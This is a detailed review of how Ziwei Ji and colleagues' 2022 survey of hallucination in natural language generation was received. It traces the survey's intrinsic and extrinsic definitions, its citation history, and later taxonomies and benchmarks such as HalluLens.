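# Reception and influence of Ziwei Ji's hallucination survey in LLM reliability research

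## What did the survey say hallucination is?

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), by Ji, Lee and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), reviews research on hallucination, a common fault in which machine-written text reads fluently but makes no sense or departs from the material it should be based on. They posted the first version online in February 2022 and published the journal version in *ACM Computing Surveys* in March 2023 (Ji and colleagues, 2023). Ziwei Ji, the first author, was a doctoral student under Pascale Fung, the last author, and Ji's home page lists hallucination as Ji's main subject. Fung directed HKUST's Center for Artificial Intelligence Research, which produced the survey, from 2018 to 2024.

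In early 2022, natural language generation (NLG), the production of text by machine, was still mostly a set of separate tasks. To build a summarizer, a team would take a neural network, often one already trained on a large body of text, and train it on pairs of documents and summaries. For a translator, it would use pairs of sentences. Each finished system took one known kind of input and produced one known kind of output. Large language models (LLMs), general-purpose text generators that learn from very large text collections, already existed, and Ji and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. But ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, and the authors did not add a section on LLMs until 2024.

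The first part of the survey gives a general overview of definitions, causes, metrics, mitigation and future work. The second part goes task by task through abstractive summarization (summaries in new words instead of copied sentences), dialogue, question answering, turning tables and other data into prose, machine translation, and text about images.

Even the survey's general chapters rely heavily on having an input to check the text against. Ji and colleagues say the main cause of hallucination in training data is a mismatch between the inputs and the target texts. One example is WikiBio, a dataset that pairs the fact box of a Wikipedia biography with the article's first sentence. In 62% of cases the sentence contains information that the box lacks, so a system trained on these pairs learns to add information that its input doesn't contain. Several of the metrics also compare the text with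 its input. In one method, software writes questions about the generated text, answers them from both that text and the source, and scores how well the answers match. Most of the mitigation methods clean the training pairs or make the network attend more closely to the input, and some correct drafts afterwards.

### The definition and the two types

Ji and colleagues defined hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". They took the word from psychology, where it means a perception without a matching stimulus. The source is the material a reader checks the output against, such as the document a system had to summarize. The survey makes little use of "nonsensical" after this definition, and it distinguishes two types of hallucination by how the output relates to the source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an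 extrinsic hallucination is output that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

The survey's worked example is a short news passage about vaccines. According to the passage, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have begun. One summary puts the Ebola approval in 2021, which is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the passage. Another summary adds that China has already started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. The passage doesn't name a country, so this hallucination is extrinsic: a reader can't tell from the passage alone whether the claim is right.

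The passage and the sentence about China come from *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, in which Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) sorted the mistakes of summarization systems into seven categories. They called the sentence an "Out of Article Error" because they held that a summary should contain only what a reader can deduce from the article. Ji and colleagues were more lenient, writing that an extrinsic hallucination can be true because it may come from correct information outside the source.

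A real case of this appears in Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, a study by researchers at Google. A version of OpenAI's GPT summarized a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as Conservative candidate for mayor of London, and dated the election to 2016. The article nowhere gives that year. The date is therefore an extrinsic hallucination, and it is correct; the BBC journalist's own one-sentence summary had it too. (The same machine summary called the candidate "Zac Goldwin", which is an extrinsic hallucination of the ordinary bad sort.)

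Maynez and colleagues also measured how often such additions are true. For 500 BBC articles, three annotators marked unsupported words in summaries written by four systems and by the journalists themselves. Between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained a hallucination, more often extrinsic than intrinsic. So did 77% of the journalists' summaries, because these were originally the articles' introductory sentences and often included facts that the body did not repeat. Annotators then checked the hallucinated machine summaries using Wikipedia and Google, and found over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations to be wrong. A summary counted as factual only if all three annotators agreed, so the real share of true additions may be somewhat higher. Still, for the systems of 2020, an extrinsic hallucination was a fairly reliable sign of an error. The researchers presumed the journalists' sentences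 were true and did not check them, so the label "hallucination" covered both machine additions that were nearly all false and human additions that were probably nearly all true.

Ji and colleagues were cautious about true information that a text adds to its source. Such additions can make the text more informative, but they reported that most researchers treated them as a risk because nobody can verify them from the source.

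### Faithfulness and factuality

A statement can be true even if the source doesn't support it, so Ji and colleagues distinguished faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with the facts. They defined hallucination as the opposite of faithfulness. On this definition, a summary that accurately repeats a newspaper's mistake contains no hallucination, even though it is false. The date in the London summary is correct but still counts as a hallucination because the source doesn't support it. The survey's introduction gives a starker example, in which a language model hallucinates by reproducing a real person's phone number from its training data, because the number was not in the input.

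Researchers had used "factuality" and "faithfulness" inconsistently, and Ji and colleagues tried to clarify the terms. Maynez and colleagues had used "factuality" to mean agreement with world knowledge. Others took the input as the fact, which makes factuality and faithfulness the same thing. Pagnoni and colleagues, for example, stated explicitly that in summarization the "world" is the article. Ji and colleagues adopted the usage of Maynez and colleagues because they thought it clearer to keep source knowledge and world knowledge apart. But they did not keep them apart in a passage on future metrics, where they call a string of words intrinsic if it is "wrong or nonsensical" and extrinsic if it is absent from the source. A false statement about something the source never mentions would then be both intrinsic and extrinsic.

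### Where the two types came from

The survey attributes the division into two types to previous work and cites three papers for it. The most important is the 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues. The three papers define the boundary between the types differently.

Maynez and colleagues sorted hallucinations by where the material comes from. An intrinsic hallucination combines terms or ideas from the document into something the document does not support. An extrinsic one adds material from outside the document. For example, one of their systems wrote of "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Khan and the office of mayor both appear in the article, but nothing there confirms that Khan had held the office, so they classed the phrase as intrinsic, regardless of whether the article contradicts it.

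The contradiction test appears in Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, an earlier survey of that one task. They called an error intrinsic if the source contradicts it and extrinsic if the source is "neutral" towards it, and treated these as the same types that Maynez and colleagues had described. In their example, an article reports an earthquake in northern Italy. A summary moves the earthquake to central Italy, which is intrinsic, and adds that it killed at least seven people, which they call extrinsic. (The article also mentions that there were no immediate reports of injuries, so even this illustration is arguable.)

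Ji and colleagues adopted the contradiction test, which can give the opposite answer to the older one. They class the wrong year in the Ebola summary, 2021, as intrinsic because it contradicts the passage. But 2021 appears nowhere in the passage, and Maynez and colleagues had classed a wrong first name, "Nigel" for Zac Goldsmith, as extrinsic because the name was not in the document. By their test, the survey's standard example of an intrinsic hallucination would be extrinsic. The phrase about Khan is intrinsic by the older test but extrinsic by the survey's, since the article neither confirms it nor rules it out. The two tests agree on Pagnoni and colleagues' example of a wrong date, in which the FDA approves the Ebola vaccine in 2014. Both class the error as intrinsic because that year appears in the passage, where it refers to the outbreak.

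Sorting hallucinations by origin is a guess at their cause. Maynez and colleagues suspected that intrinsic hallucinations come from a poor grasp of the document, and extrinsic ones from a system that starts writing freely. Sorting by contradiction helps a reader decide how to check the output, and whether the source alone is enough to do so. Confusing the two tests mattered little in 2022 because, as Ji and colleagues noted, most metrics did not distinguish the types anyway.

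The third paper is *Neural Path Hunter* (Dziri, Madotto and colleagues, 2021); Andrea Madotto was also an author of the survey. It applies the types to dialogue systems that draw on a knowledge graph, a network of facts stored as subject, relation and object. An extrinsic hallucination introduces something with no matching fact in the relevant part of the graph, and an intrinsic one connects the graph's entities wrongly. Annotators judged 1,500 replies from a system based on OpenAI's GPT-2, 300 for each of five ways of choosing the next word. Between 18% and 28% of replies contained only extrinsic hallucinations, and between 2% and 7% contained only intrinsic ones.

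The types were already in use, including outside summarization, but Ji and colleagues applied them more broadly. The earlier surveys they knew of each covered a single task, such as summarization or translation. They applied the same two labels to every task they reviewed and gave examples of each, so that someone working on translation could recognize the same problem in work on sports reports and perhaps borrow a remedy.

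| Task | Source | Intrinsic example | Extrinsic example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | The news passage on vaccines | Ebola vaccine approved in 2021 | China has begun COVID-19 vaccine trials |
| Hotel-booking dialogue | A record with the hotel's name and a moderate price range | The hotel is in a high price range | The hotel is in San Diego |
| Data to text | A basketball table: 18 wins, 5 losses | The team's record is 18–4 | The team has won six of its last seven games |
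| Translation | A Chinese sentence: Mike goes to the bookstore on Thursday | Jerry doesn't go | Mike goes happily, with his friend |
| Image captioning | A photograph of a chest of drawers | There is a mirror on top | There are letters inside the drawers |
| Question answering | World knowledge in one chapter, Wikipedia pages in another | The Dow Jones index consists of 30 stock indexes | A Sadducee is a person who acts deceitfully |

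The labels fit some tasks less well than they appear to in the table. Translation researchers already had their own categories, including "detached" output, which has no connection to the original. In one case, a system translated a German sentence about stricter controls into an English remark that blood alone moves the wheel of history. Ji and colleagues described these categories but led with intrinsic and extrinsic, for consistency with the other tasks.

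### What counts as the source

Both types of hallucination depend on the source, and what counts as the source varies by task. Ji and colleagues warned that the criteria for hallucination differ across tasks. This variation is not a problem in summarization, translation and data-to-text generation, because the system receives one definite input and a reader can compare the output with it.

The survey defines the source more loosely for dialogue, where it may be the conversation so far, external facts, or both. Ji and colleagues also suggest treating a chatbot's self-contradiction as intrinsic hallucination, which makes the system's earlier replies part of the source. Open-ended chat often has no external material, which they concede makes checking facts almost impossible.

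The scheme works less well for question answering. Ji and colleagues noted that researchers had no standard definition of hallucination for this task, yet the general part of their survey describes the literature as mainly concerned with intrinsic hallucination "where the source is the world knowledge". On that reading, any false answer contradicts the source, even if nobody gave the system a document. Faithfulness to the source then means the same as factual correctness, so the distinction that Ji and colleagues took from Maynez and colleagues is lost. Extrinsic hallucinations that are true also become impossible, because a true statement cannot be missing from a source that contains everything known.

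The chapter on question answering instead uses Wikipedia pages as the sources, and Ji and colleagues find one hallucination of each type. The answer about the Dow Jones index is intrinsic because it conflicts with Wikipedia, which describes an index of 30 companies. The odd definition of "Sadducee" (historically, a member of a Jewish group of the Second Temple period) is extrinsic because readers cannot verify it from the pages. If Ji and colleagues had checked that definition against world knowledge, as the general part proposes, and found it false, they would have had to call it intrinsic, even though only the source had changed.

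The same chapter covers TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions on which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested the truthfulness of GPT-3 and other general-purpose models. The models answered from what they had learned in training, without a source document to contradict. A false answer therefore counts as a hallucination only if the source is taken to be the world, in which case "hallucination" means little more than a factual error.

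## How did the survey become a standard citation, and what is it cited for?

The survey came out shortly before interest in its subject took off. Ji and colleagues posted the first version on 8 February 2022 and the fifth on 7 November. *ACM Computing Surveys* accepted the paper that month, according to Ji's publication list, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The journal version followed on 3 March 2023, so people who looked it up that spring were reading a paper finished before ChatGPT's release.

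In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly the subject grew. They searched for the words "hallucination" and "confabulation" in 12,418 papers from the main conferences and two journals of natural language processing (NLP), the field that includes NLG. They also checked which papers mentioned human evaluation.

| Year | Papers mentioning hallucination | Share of all papers | Share of these also mentioning human evaluation |
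|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 36 | 2.0% | 63.9% |
| 2020 | 57 | 3.4% | 70.2% |
| 2021 | 79 | 4.9% | 67.1% |
| 2022 | 136 | 8.0% | 66.9% |
| 2023 | 349 | 13.7% | 56.7% |
| 2024 | 748 | 24.5% | 43.6% |

Over three quarters of the papers that mention hallucination date from 2023 and 2024, so probably many of their authors were new to the topic. Newcomers needed a definition they could cite. The survey gave one in a single sentence, named two types of hallucination, and appeared in a well-known journal. Earlier surveys each dealt with one task, but Ji and colleagues covered summarization, translation, dialogue and question answering, all of which ChatGPT could do. This probably explains much of the survey's success, though it is an inference from the timing and the contents. The survey explains little of the growth in research on hallucination, because the share of papers mentioning it had already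 quadrupled between 2019 and 2022, and ChatGPT is a more obvious cause of the growth after that.

### How often do researchers cite it?

The available citation counts for the survey come from Ji's CV and home page and do not form a single series. The CV lists 954 citations without giving a date or database. It also lists a prize from a November 2023 conference, so the figure dates from then or later. In a 2024 entry on the home page, Ji reports more than 2,100. That entry names Google Scholar only for Ji's overall citations, but the survey's figure presumably comes from there too. If the CV also used Google Scholar, the count more than doubled in about a year.

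The newest figure is lower, at 1,469 citations. It comes from Rankless' *Ziwei Ji*, a 2026 author profile based on the open database OpenAlex. This doesn't mean that citations have fallen, because Rankless counts only citations from indexed papers that have themselves been cited, which leaves out many recent papers. By the same count, the survey has nearly four times as many citations as the next paper on the profile, the group's 2023 study of ChatGPT (388).

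The profile's citation total for Ji is less useful because it includes papers on the theory of gradient descent by a different researcher also named Ziwei Ji. Only the counts for individual papers are safe to use.

### The survey's authors test ChatGPT

*A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity* (Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to apply the survey's two types of hallucination to ChatGPT. Eight of its thirteen authors, including Ji and Fung, had also worked on the survey. The paper first appeared on 8 February 2023, exactly a year after the survey. As far as its authors knew, nobody outside OpenAI had yet published a benchmark of ChatGPT.

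They tested the 15 December 2022 version of ChatGPT on questions from 23 public datasets. OpenAI had not yet released an API for the model, so they had to use the chat website. This kept the samples small, at 30 to 200 items per task.

Two of their tests concerned factuality. In the first, ChatGPT judged claims about COVID-19. It was right on 46 of 50 scientific claims and on 22 of 30 social ones, not counting the claims it declined to judge. The second used 66 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common human misconceptions. ChatGPT failed to answer truthfully 35.38% of the time. (That percentage fits 23 out of 65, so they may have left out one answer.)

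Bang and colleagues looked for hallucinations in what ChatGPT had written for the other tasks, rather than running a separate test. They reported that they often found extrinsic hallucinations, in which ChatGPT added things that were not in the text it was given, for example in translation and question answering. They found barely any intrinsic ones, in which it contradicted that text. In a CV summary of the study, Ji attributes the extrinsic hallucinations to the model's "parametric memory", meaning what it has retained from training.

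The evidence for this is fairly weak. Bang and colleagues gave examples of each type but no counts, so "often" and "barely" are their impressions. They also counted true additions as extrinsic hallucinations, as the survey does. Maynez and colleagues had found most extrinsic hallucinations to be wrong, but nobody can assume the same of ChatGPT, because Bang and colleagues did not report how many of its additions were true. Their finding concerns how the output relates to the source, and it would be a mistake to read it as saying that most of ChatGPT's factual errors came from memory. (Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, have since built a benchmark with separate tests for the two types.)

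One of the dialogue tests shows why true additions matter. Bang and colleagues gave ChatGPT 50 conversations, each with a set of related facts, and asked it to reply. Human judges found that the replies were fluent and used the facts. But on FeQA, an automatic metric of faithfulness, ChatGPT scored 15, against 48 for the best system trained for the task. Its other automatic scores were mostly low too. Bang and colleagues suspected the reason was that ChatGPT wrote longer replies than the reference answers and added material from memory. A metric that compares a reply with a fixed source tends to penalize such material even if it is correct and welcome to the user. In a chatbot that books hotels, however, a detail that isn't in the database can send someone to the wrong place, and Bang and colleagues considered ChatGPT's additions in that kind of dialogue undesirable.

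Bang and colleagues' labels also differ from those in part of the survey. The survey's general chapters treat world knowledge as the source in question answering, so a false answer from a model's memory would be intrinsic. In the ChatGPT study, they label the same answer extrinsic and do not discuss the change.

### What citing papers take from it

Many papers cite the survey only in a background sentence. Bang and colleagues, for instance, cite it in their conclusion when they remark that ChatGPT, like other LLMs, "still makes things up". Such a citation doesn't depend on how the survey defines hallucination or on the two types it distinguishes.

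Other papers adopt the survey's definition, and some change it. In 2023, one review of hallucination in LLMs repeated the definition and its two types almost word for word. Another credited the survey with a definition that covers text that contradicts the facts as well as text that contradicts the source. Bang and colleagues, most of whom had co-written the survey, went further and defined hallucination as "nonfactual, untruthful information", citing the survey among their references. But Ji and colleagues had kept factuality separate from hallucination. Later in the same section, Bang and colleagues returned to the survey's usage and described some extrinsic hallucinations as factual, which their opening definition would rule out.

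The change affects what researchers count as a hallucination. If the word means untrue information, a summary that repeats a newspaper's mistake contains a hallucination, and one that silently corrects the mistake does not. The survey's definition reverses both labels. Two researchers could therefore cite the same survey and classify both summaries differently.

Schmidtová and colleagues accurately restate the survey's definition and its two types of hallucination. They place the survey among works that define hallucination by faithfulness to the input, and say a later survey by Lei Huang and colleagues extends this approach with finer categories.

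Schmidtová and colleagues also draw on a less famous part of Ji's survey, about how people judge hallucination. Ji and colleagues had identified two main methods, in which annotators either score each text individually or compare several texts, such as the outputs of two systems. Schmidtová and colleagues found only one other survey that discussed human evaluation in any detail, a 2022 review of faithfulness by Wei Li and colleagues, and used both as the starting point for their own survey.

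### Did citation bring agreement?

A widely cited definition could have made results easier to compare if researchers used it when they measured hallucination. Schmidtová and colleagues examined whether they did. Of the 1,405 papers that mentioned hallucination, 731 also mentioned human evaluation. The team ranked these by how often the terms appeared, read the top 150, and kept those in which people had judged hallucinations in text. After they removed six papers that reused older annotations, 61 remained, with 64 separate evaluations. Most dated from 2023 or 2024, when Ji's survey was easy to find. One team member recorded each paper's details, and two later rechecked all the entries.

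They compared the definitions on three points. The first was what the annotators checked the text against. In every task, this was most often the input. Only seven papers used external knowledge, and in eleven it was unclear what the annotators had used. This is consistent with the survey's view that hallucination is a matter of faithfulness, but the survey may have had little to do with it. Thirty-one of the 64 evaluations concerned summarization and nine concerned turning data into text, and researchers in both tasks normally compare the output with the input anyway. Practices varied most in question answering, where the survey itself was unclear about the source.

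The second point was whether a hallucination must contradict the source or only lack support in it. Schmidtová and colleagues found that the papers were generally vague about this, although the survey's two types are based on the same distinction and a standard reference might have been expected to help most here. A study that counts only contradictions will find fewer hallucinations than one that also counts unsupported additions, possibly far fewer if Bang and colleagues' impression of ChatGPT was right. Without knowing which rule a study used, a reader cannot tell whether a lower rate means a better system.

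The third point was the number of categories. Twenty-four papers treated hallucination as a single phenomenon, 20 divided it into several types or degrees, and 12 used a choice between two outcomes, such as hallucinated or not. Eleven were unclear. (These add up to slightly more than 64.)

Five evaluations had no definition of hallucination, and some of the others had definitions far from the survey's. In one medical study, annotators looked for "missing or incorrect information" that could lead to mistakes in treatment after a patient leaves hospital. This includes omissions, whereas Ji and colleagues defined hallucination as something in the generated text. Another study separated major from minor errors by whether a newspaper would have to print a correction. Annotators in a third were instructed to give a zero to text with "no stuff that is not factual" and a one to gibberish.

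A study may reasonably use a special definition of hallucination. In a discharge summary, for example, a missing drug allergy may do as much harm as an invented one, but the survey's definition would not cover the omission. However, readers often cannot find out how annotators applied a definition. Schmidtová and colleagues found no annotation guidelines for 18 of the 64 evaluations, and only six evaluations gave annotators examples. In 27 cases, the researchers did not report how far annotators agreed, so it is hard to know whether even those within one study understood hallucination the same way.

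The sample leans towards summarization, leaves out images, and covers only studies with human judges. Such studies are a shrinking part of the field, as the table above shows, while the number of papers using an LLM as the judge rose from one in 2023 to 40 in 2024. The 64 evaluations therefore provide little evidence of how automatic benchmarks define hallucination.

However, an earlier and broader review reached a similar conclusion. *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP*, by Pranav Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2024), examined 103 publications and found that the field did not agree on what "hallucination" means. It also surveyed 171 practitioners, whose views varied, and called for explicit definitions. Schmidtová and colleagues cite the audit for the point that researchers use the word in diverse and sometimes conflicting ways, which makes it hard to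 assess models systematically.

Neither review can show whether definitions would have been even more scattered without Ji and colleagues' survey. But both cover years when researchers could have adopted the survey's definition, and many did not.

Schmidtová and colleagues recommend that researchers reuse published definitions where they can and state their position on each of the three points. Ji and colleagues let the source vary from task to task, and they count both contradictions and unsupported additions as hallucinations. An author who cites their survey therefore still has to say what the annotators checked the text against and how they treated additions that turned out to be true.

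## Do the survey's two types still fit large language models?

The survey's two types, intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, are defined relative to a source, and a chatbot often has none. If a user asks who King Afonso II of Portugal's mother was without supplying a document, the model answers from what it retained in training. By Ji and colleagues' definitions, a wrong name could be an intrinsic hallucination if the source is world knowledge, an extrinsic one if the source is the question, or neither. Since 2023, some researchers have replaced the two types and others have broadened them. Ji and Bang later kept the names but changed the definitions.

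### New categories

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) give the question about Afonso as an example in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*. Their survey, which first appeared online in September 2023, sorts hallucinations by what the output conflicts with. An input-conflicting hallucination departs from what the user supplied, as when a model summarizes a note about "my friend Hill" and calls him Lucas. A context-conflicting hallucination departs from the model's own earlier text. For example, an answer about the NBA's commissioner begins with Adam Silver and later calls him Stern. Naming the wrong queen as Afonso's mother is fact-conflicting because it contradicts established knowledge.

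The word "conflicting" in Zhang and colleagues' categories is a bit misleading. They gave Llama 3.1 70B several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple in Japan Jobs's mentor had returned to. The model named Eihei-ji, which the paragraphs never mention. Zhang and colleagues call this a clear case of input-conflicting hallucination, though Ji and colleagues would have called it extrinsic. To keep the standard clear, they also count all unverifiable content as fact-conflicting. They concede that this is debatable, since an idea for a research paper may be good even though nobody can check it against world knowledge.

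Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, say they built on Ji's survey but divide hallucinations into factuality and faithfulness types. (This is Lei Huang, not the Huang of the 2021 survey on summarization.) Factuality hallucinations are either contradictions of known facts, such as crediting Edison with the telephone, or fabrications, such as a "Parisian tiger" that the building of the Eiffel Tower drove to extinction. Faithfulness hallucinations come in three kinds:

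- Instruction inconsistency: a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model answers the question.
- Context inconsistency: a summary puts the source of the Nile in mountain ranges when the document says the Great Lakes region.
- Logical inconsistency: a model correctly reduces 2x + 3 = 11 to 2x = 8, then divides by 2 and gets 3. (The survey's running text gives the model's wrong answer as 4, which is the right one.)

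In 2022 a hallucination was text that strayed from its source. The algebra slip shows that the term later came to include ordinary mistakes in arithmetic.

Huang and colleagues also changed the definition of extrinsic hallucination, the older type they set out to replace. Their introduction gives Ji's definition correctly, but their chapter on definitions describes it as output that nobody can verify from "the provided source context or external knowledge bases". Adding external knowledge bases excludes true additions that those sources confirm. The correct election date in the summary about Zac Goldsmith is extrinsic under Ji's definition, but not under the new one, because an encyclopedia confirms it. The new definition also excludes false additions that an encyclopedia refutes, and these aren't intrinsic either if they don't conflict with the source. Most of the extrinsic hallucinations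 that Maynez and colleagues found in 2020 were false, and many of them would probably fit neither type as Huang and colleagues describe them.

### The survey's own extension

Huang and colleagues justified a new survey partly by saying that Ji and colleagues' survey left out LLMs. This is true of the journal version, but the sixth online version, posted in February 2024, added a Section 13 on LLMs, which a footnote dates to January. Huang and colleagues could not have known about that section when they first posted their survey in November 2023. However, they kept the remark in a later revision, which must date from July 2024 or after because it mentions Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race that month.

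In Section 13, Ji and colleagues write that hallucination "takes on a broader definition" in LLMs, including deviations from world knowledge as well as from the input, and that it tends to be extrinsic. They did not rewrite their earlier chapters to match, so Version 6 keeps hallucination and factuality separate in Section 2 but merges them in Section 13. "Extrinsic" also changes meaning, and in Section 13 it mostly means that a model's open-ended answer is wrong.

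### The reversal in HalluLens

In April 2025, Bang and colleagues went the other way. Bang and Ji, the first two authors of *HalluLens*, did the work as interns at Meta, and Fung was again the last author. They kept the names "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but specified a source for each:

- An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input context. It contradicts the input or lacks support in it.
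- An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and the input neither supports nor refutes it.

Neither type uses world knowledge as a source. Bang and colleagues criticize Zhang's and Huang's surveys for conflating hallucination with factuality, though the criticism applies equally to Section 13, which Bang, Ji and Fung had co-written. Bang and colleagues argue that judging factuality requires an authority outside the model, which can be hard to define and even controversial, whereas hallucination can be judged against material the model had access to. Hallucination and factual error also have different remedies. Having a model decline to answer when it is unsure reduces hallucination but adds no knowledge, while letting it look things up makes its answers more factually accurate.

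Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already distinguished hallucination from factuality in *Factuality of Large Language Models*, noting that an accurate response can still contain a hallucination if it gives more than the user asked for. But they judged hallucination against the given source. Bang and colleagues added the training data as a source.

Bang and colleagues do not count a wrong answer as a hallucination if any part of the model's training data supports it, which has some odd results. Suppose someone asks in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, and a model whose training data ends in September 2023 says Tokyo. The answer is wrong, but Bang and colleagues say it is not a hallucination. Taken strictly, their rule would also cover a model trained on pages about the Paris games, since older pages in its data still describe Tokyo as the latest. Huang and colleagues count it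 as a hallucination when a model says Edison invented the light bulb because its training data often repeats the claim. For Bang and colleagues, this is only a factual error.

### What the benchmark measures

For intrinsic hallucination, Bang and colleagues recommend existing benchmarks. On one of these, which tests summaries of news articles, GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of only 1.5% in December 2024. They built three new tests for extrinsic hallucination and ran them on 13 models, all from 2024:

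- PreciseWikiQA has 5,000 short questions, which an LLM writes afresh from Wikipedia pages for each run so that models cannot memorize them. The pages range evenly from obscure to prominent.
- LongWiki has 250 prompts that need at least a paragraph in reply. Software splits each reply into separate claims and checks them against Wikipedia.
- NonExistentRefusal asks about things that do not exist. Some are species and medicines with names recombined from real ones, and others are businesses, events and products that LLMs made up, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. A model fails if it treats the thing as real.

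| Model | Short questions refused | Wrong when it answered | Correct, of all short questions | Supported claims in long answers | Invented things treated as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 45% | 53% | 71% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 27% | 32% | 57% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57% | 56% | 19% | 57% | 37% |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 81% | 17% | 39% | 86% |

Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest error rate on the short questions it answered, but it refused more than half of them. GPT-4o rarely refused, and it gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Every model accepted recombined names more often than made-up businesses and products. GPT-4o, for example, treated 66% of the former as real and 19% of the latter. (The paper's running text has this the wrong way round.)

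These results are useful, but they do little to support the new definition. Researchers outside a company can rarely see what data it used to train a model, so Bang and colleagues use substitutes. They assume that the models were trained on Wikipedia, and count a wrong answer to a Wikipedia question as inconsistent with the training data. But the wrong answer may appear elsewhere in that data, in which case it is not a hallucination under their own definition. They cannot check this, so in practice they mark answers right or wrong against Wikipedia, as in a factuality test.

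Questions about invented things avoid that problem, because Bang and colleagues searched the web for the made-up names and checked the recombined ones against databases of species and medicines. But anything a model claims about a nonexistent bookstore is both false and unsupported, so it counts as an error under either definition. The definitions differ on outdated answers and popular misconceptions, which none of the three tests is designed to isolate. PreciseWikiQA and LongWiki are meant to leave out questions that a model had no chance of learning to answer, and they score refusals separately. Both precautions are good practice under either definition. A developer with access to the training data could check more directly whether it supports an answer, though searching trillions of words is also difficult.

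### Four outputs under four schemes

The table applies each scheme to four outputs. The first three come from *HalluLens*, where the supplied document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and the model answers "Paris". The fourth is the kind of true addition found in the Goldsmith summary.

| Output | Ji and colleagues, Section 2 | Zhang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Bang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
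| Outdated answer about the Olympics, no document | Unclear; intrinsic if the source is world knowledge | Fact-conflicting | Factuality: contradiction | Not a hallucination |
| True answer that contradicts the supplied document | Intrinsic | Input-conflicting | Faithfulness: context inconsistency | Intrinsic |
| Description of an invented bookstore, no document | Unclear; intrinsic if the source is world knowledge | Fact-conflicting | Factuality: fabrication | Extrinsic |
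| True addition that the summarized document does not support | Extrinsic | Input-conflicting | Probably faithfulness: context inconsistency | Intrinsic; also extrinsic if the training data lack it |

All four schemes agree on the answer that contradicts its document, which is the case closest to the older tasks. The 2022 definitions are hard to apply to the two answers given without a document, a problem the newer schemes rightly address.

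The true addition is harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues' temple example suggests that it is input-conflicting. Huang and colleagues do not discuss true additions directly, but they count it as a hallucination when a model's summary adds "from South Korea" to the name Dr. Kim. They class a similar unsupported assumption, about a nurse's sex, as context inconsistency.

Under Bang and colleagues' definitions, a true addition that the input neither supports nor refutes is intrinsic, because the input does not support it. It is also extrinsic if it has no basis in the training data, as when the model guesses correctly. If the model learned the fact from that data, the addition is only intrinsic. A false addition with no basis in the training data is also both types. The two types therefore overlap, and a true addition that Ji and colleagues called extrinsic in 2022 is normally intrinsic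 under the 2025 definitions. Bang and colleagues present their types as aligned with the original ones, which is hard to reconcile with this change.

### Which scheme do researchers use?

No scheme has displaced the others. Huang and colleagues' division has been useful for sorting errors in detail. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) expanded it to 11 categories and trained models to detect, locate and correct each kind. Their category of "baseless information" applies only to tasks that require strict adherence to the context, so an added fact can be an error in a summary but welcome in an essay. Their 14-billion-parameter model correctly judged whether a text contained a hallucination 89% of the time on their own test set. It often passed wrong facts and faulty inferences from facts as correct, which Xu and colleagues attributed mainly to missing background knowledge. A detector needs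 such knowledge to notice a factual error, whereas it can find a conflict with a document by comparing the two texts.

*Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) describes Ji's types as designed mainly for task-specific models, and uses Huang's scheme to class invented references as factuality hallucinations. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, also labels hallucinations by factuality and faithfulness. But its questions come without documents, and annotators mark a faithfulness hallucination when the answer misinterprets the question. This definition of faithfulness is much narrower than Ji's or Huang's.

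The original types fit best when there is a source document. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) sets factuality aside and uses "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" for two kinds of unfaithfulness in summaries and in answers based on retrieved documents. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the source-based definitions but says that extrinsic additions may be acceptable or even necessary in creative writing and conversation. The 2022 definitions work about as well for a system that retrieves documents before it answers as they did for a summarizer, because both have a source to compare the output with.

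Other authors define the two terms differently. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, defines extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with "training data or reality", combining the two standards that Bang and colleagues wanted to separate. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (2026), extrinsic hallucinations come from questions about things too recent for the model or absent from its training data. *Unmasking Hallucinations* (2026) defines intrinsic hallucinations as errors from a mismatch between what the model has learned and the facts, so an incorrectly recalled date would be intrinsic there but extrinsic in *HalluLens*. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites Ji's survey for the idea that intrinsic hallucinations come from internal inconsistency, although the survey defines them as output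 that contradicts the source.

Some papers use Bang and colleagues' version. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts it but refers to knowledge the model "is expected to have encountered" in training, which is a more realistic standard than the training data itself. It also warns that differences in results across benchmarks partly reflect the benchmarks' different definitions.

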